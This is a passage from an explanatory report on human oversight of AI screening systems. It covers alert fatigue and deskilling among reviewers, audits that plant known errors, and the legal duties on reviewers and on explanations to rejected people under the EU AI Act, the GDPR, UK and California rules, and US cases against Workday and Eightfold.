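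Clinicians dismissed 29% (roughly 2,200) of the alerts they judged for patients later classed as having sepsis. They were more likely to dismiss an alert when the patient lacked the typical symptoms, and during evening and night shifts. Some of these dismissals may have been right at the time, because clinicians recorded whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. Still, the pattern suggests that people reviewing screening decisions may dismiss the system's warnings most readily in unusual cases, where their own judgement is also weakest.

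*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023 staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from another sepsis system, the Epic Sepsis Model. It attributes this to alert fatigue and the burden on staff as much as to the model's failures. The 13% and the 89% aren't strictly comparable, because acknowledging an alert isn't the same as recording a judgement. The two systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how hospitals introduced them.

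Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts, but this may hide the ones that matter. When researchers simulated muting alerts from a newer version of Epic's model, its AUC fell to 0.53, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off false alarms early, and muting those patients' alerts also hides the later, correct ones. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that an eight-hour silence after each alert would greatly reduce alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false.

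A hospital can also have someone screen alerts before they reach the doctor. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses received the alerts first and passed on about 55% of them. A junior reader could filter rejected files for a senior reviewer in the same way, but the senior reviewer would never see the false rejections that the junior reader missed.

Fatigue is likely to be worse with rejections than with sepsis alerts, because fewer of the flagged cases would be errors. Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they judged, but if a screening system flagged the 1,000 rejections nearest the cut-off for a second look, only 40 (4%) would be wrong. Fatigue would also affect override rates differently. Tired doctors miss patients who need attention by dismissing alerts, which raises their override rate, whereas tired reviewers miss people who were wrongly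 rejected by confirming the rejections, which lowers theirs.

Doctors' responses to prescription warnings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Weingart and colleagues (2003) studied how often primary-care physicians overrode such warnings, and Ancker and colleagues (2017) examined the effects of workload and repeated alerts. Wang and Baiocchi cite both studies as evidence of alert fatigue. But a doctor who dismisses a warning she has seen many times may be tired of it or may know that it doesn't apply to this patient. No one can tell which from a rising override rate without checking which of the dismissed warnings were right.

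### Loss of the reviewer's own skill

Reviewers who rely on a system for months get less practice at judging files themselves. They may not notice any loss of skill while the system is there to help, and an employer that measures only their assisted decisions won't notice either. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* criticizes existing long-term studies for tracking whether people rely on AI appropriately but not whether they can still reason without it.

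Much of the current concern comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study from several centres on the risk that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy after working with AI. The study suits the question well because its subjects were experienced doctors doing their ordinary work. But without random assignment, changes in patients, staff or workload could look like a loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi cite the study as one source of the concern and describe the evidence that deskilling occurs as "nascent".

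Even a randomised estimate of the skilling effect doesn't separate lost skill from missed learning, because it compares people who have lost the system's help with people who never had it. Suppose both groups start by finding 40% of false rejections. After six months of practice, the unaided group finds 50%, while the assisted group still finds 40% when the system is taken away. The skilling effect is −10 points, although the assisted reviewers have lost no skill and have only missed the chance to improve. For an organisation hiring new reviewers, missed learning may well be the bigger risk. The hotline workers in Allegheny had learned their job before the county introduced its score, but their successors will learn it with the score already in use.

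*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and academic staff at a German institute over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% of participants to 95.7%, and participants became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems correct. In the last survey, accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest. Because both figures come from the same survey, they don't show whether skill declined over time. Each survey had between 21 and 36 participants, some of whom changed between surveys, and there was no comparison group. At most, the study suggests that heavy users may come to doubt their ability to check an answer, a skill reviewers need.

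Losing skill isn't inevitable. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* also describes a study by Riedl and Bogert that followed chess players who had access to AI feedback. Whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use it. However, chess players have a strong reason to study their mistakes and a program that can show them what they should have played.

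### Explanations at first, a track record later

Rahman and colleagues interviewed the Australian intensive-care clinicians who weren't much bothered by conflicting explanations, and concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians are first deciding whether an unfamiliar tool looks useful. Later, clinicians rely on their experience of how useful the tool is, and explanations become less important, particularly for experts. When discussing what would keep their trust, 11 of the 14 clinicians mentioned things like repeated exposure, consistent performance and seeing how patients turned out.

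This forecast is plausible, but nobody observed the clinicians stop reading explanations. They were looking at a prototype in a single interview, and the decision tools they had used before weren't based on AI.

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a model that suggests which treatment a new patient needs. The psychologists first tried to make sense of the model, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided under what conditions they would rely on it. Explanations helped them do this, especially those that showed the factors for and against a prediction, but to keep trusting the model, they wanted continuing data on how well it performed.

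A reviewer of rejections gets almost no evidence from her daily work of whether the system was right. She may still stop reading its explanations just because she has got used to them, and then she is trusting the system without knowing its reasons or its results. Regular audits of rejected cases are the closest she can get to a track record, so they become more important as the explanations become routine.

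None of these studies measured whether people still read the explanations after the first few weeks. TREWS showed clinicians the factors behind each alert before they recorded a judgement. They recorded one for 89% of alerts, but could have done so without reading the factors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes interviews with 20 clinicians that began 6 to 11 months after TREWS came into use at their hospital. That timing is about right for studying long-term use, but people may not remember, or admit, how often they skip an explanation.

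An organisation could easily collect the missing data on whether reviewers keep reading the reasons. If reviewers have to click to see the reasons, it can count the clicks each month. If the reasons are always on screen, it can occasionally show one that plainly contradicts the file, such as "licence not shown" above a scanned licence, and record how many reviewers object. If reviewers objected to nine in ten of these in the first month but only three in ten in the sixth, they would have largely stopped reading the reasons.

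### What to monitor

Override precision is the easiest figure to track, but it is noisy from month to month. If 10 of 50 overrides prove right, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about 11% to 33%, so it usually takes a few months of data to see a trend.

Precision is also easy to misread. To find out how many mistakes reviewers miss, the organisation can plant some. It takes the files of people it knows to be suitable, such as successful employees who have agreed to this, changes the identifying details and puts them among the rejections. The table shows what might happen to the reviewer who reinstates 200 people, 40 of them suitable:

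| Change | Overrides | Override precision | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 20% | 40% |
| The system makes half as many false rejections | 181 | 11% | 40% |
| The reviewer reads only half of the files | 100 | 20% | 20% |
| The reviewer loses trust and overrides more freely | 400 | 12.5% | 50% |

A reviewer's precision, the share of the people she reinstates who are suitable, falls sharply when the system improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find and she is as likely as ever to reinstate unsuitable people. It doesn't change at all when she skips half of the files. A manager who saw only the precision figures would therefore worry about a reviewer whose system had improved rather than one who was skipping files.

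To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share of planted errors that reviewers find, the organisation needs to plant about 100 in each period. Adding 100 to the 9,200 rejections would double the number of mistakes in the pile, which would probably make reviewers more alert than usual. The measured share would then be higher than the share they normally find, but a decline between periods would still be informative if the number planted stayed the same.

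The time spent on each case helps to explain the other figures. A reviewer whose average falls from three minutes to one may have become more efficient or more careless, and the planted errors she misses can help show which. If she confirmed those rejections within ten seconds, she didn't read the files, and a lighter workload might help. If she spent three minutes on each, she may have found the system's reasons convincing or may no longer trust her own judgement. To check her skill directly, the organisation can give her a small batch of files each month without the system's verdicts or reasons, and compare her results with those of colleagues who have used the system for less time. The batch needs both advanced and rejected files so that she can't guess the verdicts.

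All these comparisons have to start again when the model changes. Wang and Baiocchi's definitions assume a fixed algorithm, but they point out that language models can change their behaviour as they learn about a user. Suppose an update lets the system read foreign licences but makes it undercount part-time experience. A reviewer whose training last year correctly taught her to reopen files with foreign licences will now waste time on them and miss the new mistakes. The organisation should tell her what has changed, audit a fresh sample of rejections, and plant errors of both the old and new kinds. If most of her overrides are still about licences two months later, she is still correcting for the old model's mistakes.

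## What the law requires reviewers and rejected people to be told

The law has separate duties to reviewers and rejected people, although people often call both of them transparency. One duty is to equip reviewers to override the system, and the other is to give rejected people reasons. For example, when an update enables hiring software to read foreign licences, a reviewer who keeps reopening files with those licences needs to know about the change. An applicant who lost a job because the old version couldn't read her licence needs to know why the employer turned her down and how she can object.

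### One rejection, two readers

Suppose the maintenance applicant does hold an electrical licence, issued abroad, but the software failed to read the scan and gave her 48 points instead of 68. The employer writes to her, "We did not take your application forward because it did not show the electrical licence this role requires."

That sentence is useful to her because she knows it is wrong and can send a translated copy of the licence. To the reviewer, the same sentence is a plausible reason to agree with the rejection. It would help the reviewer more to know that the software couldn't read one attachment, that a licence would lift the score above the cut-off, and that an audit found 5% of "licence not shown" rejections were wrong. Knowing about the unreadable attachment would help the applicant too, but the score and the audit figure wouldn't tell her much about what to do next.

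People who draft rejection letters usually want to close the matter and avoid a lawsuit, whereas a reviewer's screen has to leave the decision open. Showing reviewers these drafts gives them one-sided arguments for rejection, much like the rationales that made screeners at MIT Solve agree with the AI more often.

A good letter can still help rejected people correct mistakes that the reviewer misses. In the running example, the system wrongly rejects 18 people with foreign licences. If half of them reply with a readable copy, the employer recovers nine suitable applicants. A reviewer would have to read about 830 rejected files, in no particular order, to find nine.

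### What the AI Act requires for reviewers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists such systems, including software that filters job applications and systems for public benefits, emergency triage and immigration. It doesn't mention research grants, so a tool like la Caixa's would probably fall outside the list.

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority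 and support.

Neither article requires a written rationale for each rejection. A provider could help reviewers interpret the output with reason codes, source passages or error rates, so the law largely leaves open how systems should explain their decisions. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In the European Commission's experiment on biased recommendations, professionals who were warned about a discriminatory AI followed its recommendations as often as those of a fair one.

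A broader duty to train staff already applies, but lawmakers have weakened it. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that they now have to support the development of AI literacy instead. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

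### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

Many guides to the AI Act still give 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable, and the table adds the rules for older systems:

| Duty | Start date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26, for hiring and other uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
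| Articles 14 and 26, for systems in medical devices and certain other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Other existing high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, the Omnibus lets it keep selling the same tool to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An employer that buys a copy in 2029 could therefore be using a high-risk system to which Articles 14 and 26 don't apply. It isn't clear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant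 change.

Article 86 still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026, at least formally. The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86*, a page showing the law as of 27 July 2026, places the article in Chapter IX.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. According to a 2025 presentation in the Council of the EU's document register, written while the delay was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, an applicant could not use Article 86 to get an explanation today. A lawyer could reply that Annex III already names hiring software and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to. The presentation's reading seems more natural, but it doesn't bind the courts.

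### What a rejected person can ask for

Once Article 86 takes effect, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, this right applies only if the employer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

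Under these conditions, the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. An applicant could ask for an explanation even if a reviewer had spent an hour reading her file, provided that the decision was based on the system's output.

The explanation is meant to help the rejected applicant act. A business manual from the Austrian social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), describes the right to an explanation as often a prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. To do either, the applicant needs to know what role the software played. A reviewer already knows this, but needs to know where the software tends to fail. Article 86 doesn't require the employer to give the applicant that information.

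### When a reviewer's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older European law, already covers some automated rejections. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

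In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off every result. In the case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

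The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose scores decide which applicants an employer considers. But agreement between scores and outcomes is weak evidence of how strongly anyone relied on the scores, because even a perfect reviewer would confirm nearly all the rejections in the running example.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a test in British law of whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office's guidance is that reviewers should actively check recommendations, have the authority and competence to override them, and consider the other available information. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's immigration tool raises this issue because caseworkers must give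 a reason only when they reject a recommendation.

California has a similar test in its privacy regulations on automated decisions, with which businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- analyses that output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

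Without such involvement, a business that uses the technology to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, generally has to give notice beforehand and explain the technology's logic on request. People may also have a right to opt out, subject to exceptions.

Under these tests, if an employer gives its reviewer a meaningful role, applicants lose most of the special rights attached to automated decisions, including much of their right to learn how the system works. Meaningful review then largely replaces explanation to the applicant. That may be a fair exchange if the reviewer is good at finding mistakes, but an applicant whose file she misjudges gets neither a correction nor an explanation. Article 86 avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether a person was involved.

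### What counts as a reason

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

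The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The employer could tell the maintenance applicant that with a licence she would have scored 68 and gone forward, so she would know exactly what to send. But if the employer told her instead that she would have gone forward with four more years of experience, the explanation would be equally accurate but would hide the mistake.

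In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered, so the lender can't replace the real reason with one that sounds harmless. Stating only that she failed to reach a qualifying score is also insufficient.

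The official commentary on Regulation B also lets creditors calculate reason codes by comparing an applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who only just passed, or by another method that gives substantially similar results. If these rules applied to hiring, the maintenance applicant's main reason would be the missing licence, because she fell furthest below the average applicant there. "Insufficient experience", which came first when the developer compared her with a perfect application, would probably not be acceptable.

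Still, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary would allow a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The applicant can at least check such a reason against what she knows about herself.

### Allegations against Workday and Eightfold

US federal law doesn't generally require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected, so applicants who suspect discrimination may have to sue with little evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in a California federal court in 2023. According to the National Law Review, he says that he applied for dozens of jobs with employers that used Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him. He alleges that the tools discriminated against him and many others on the basis of race, age and disability.

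Workday replies that employers make the final decisions. Mobley says that some rejections arrived within hours or even minutes, which suggests to him that the software made them. Speed alone doesn't show that the software discriminated or even made the decision, since an employer can set a simple rule requiring a particular qualification. But records of when a reviewer opened a file and how long she spent on it could help show whether she or the software made the decision.

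The court has allowed the case to continue and granted preliminary certification of a collective of older applicants, which let other people apply to join the age claims until 7 March 2026. This procedural step doesn't establish that Workday's tools discriminate. In August 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026) still described the discrimination as a claim.

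*Kistler v. Eightfold*, which two job applicants filed in California in January 2026, is about disclosure rather than discrimination. The applicants allege that Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compiles data about candidates, scores their fit for a job and gives employers the results without the disclosures that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Eightfold has denied wrongdoing and says it uses data supplied by candidates and employers.

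The case depends partly on whether Eightfold's scores are "consumer reports", the legal term for reports such as background checks. If they are, an employer that intends to reject someone because of a score must first give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. This would be unusually useful for catching false rejections, because the maintenance applicant could see that the report listed no licence and correct it before the employer made a final decision.

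### How applicants judge a rejection

Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, tested whether explanations make rejections seem fairer. They asked 921 working-age people in Austria to imagine applying to be a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the process went badly, with interview questions that felt too personal, and ended in a rejection email. Participants learned that either an AI chatbot or a human recruiter had interviewed them and selected the candidates for the next round. Half also read an explanation that the top candidates had senior management experience, industry experience and at least 15 years of relevant experience.

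Participants then rated the decision and the employer from 1 to 5, with higher numbers being better:

| Average rating | AI, no explanation | AI with explanation | Person, no explanation | Person with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair outcome | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.23 |
| Fair process | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.32 |
| Good treatment | 1.69 | 2.21 | 2.06 | 2.26 |
| Would recommend the employer | 1.49 | 1.86 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

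People judged an unexplained rejection by an AI most harshly. When the AI's rejection came with an explanation, they rated its process and outcome about as fair as those of a recruiter who gave no reasons. Explanations raised ratings of outcome fairness and treatment significantly more for the AI than for the recruiter.

When a person made the decision, the explanation raised outcome fairness by only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that explanations improved all four ratings whether an AI or a person decided. All the averages were also well below the midpoint of 3, so explanations made an unpleasant rejection seem less unfair, but still not fair.

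The experiment supports giving applicants reasons as a courtesy, and perhaps because it benefits the employer. It can't show whether reasons help applicants find mistakes, because the explanation described the successful candidates and gave no detail about the applicant's own file or how the AI had judged it. Participants were also playing a role, so they had no licence of their own that the employer could have missed. A false but plausible explanation might have raised the ratings just as much.

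### What the rules leave unmeasured

None of the duties described here appears to require an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. The duties cover reviewers' training, authority, understanding and access to information, all of which probably help, but an organisation can meet them without knowing how many false rejections its reviewers find.

Suppose two employers use the same screening system. Both train their reviewers, give them full authority to override the system, and send accurate letters to rejected applicants. At each employer, the system rejects 100 suitable people. The first employer's reviewer finds 40 of them, and the second's finds five. Both employers could keep good compliance records without discovering this difference.

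Once its high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require providers to state their systems' accuracy, but a provider could truthfully report 95% accuracy for the system in the running example, even though it misses a fifth of suitable applicants. That figure also leaves out the reviewer's decisions. The Omnibus makes it easier to look for discrimination by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the provision does not oblige them to do so.

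A regulator could argue that "effective" oversight under Article 14 requires more than a trained person with an override button. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, as well as guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor systems already in use. Either document could recommend auditing confirmed rejections or planting known errors. The British regulator's audit toolkit already suggests a similar test, in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading data and checks whether reviewers disagree with the result. The toolkit is good-practice advice, so an organisation that skips the test does not automatically break the law.
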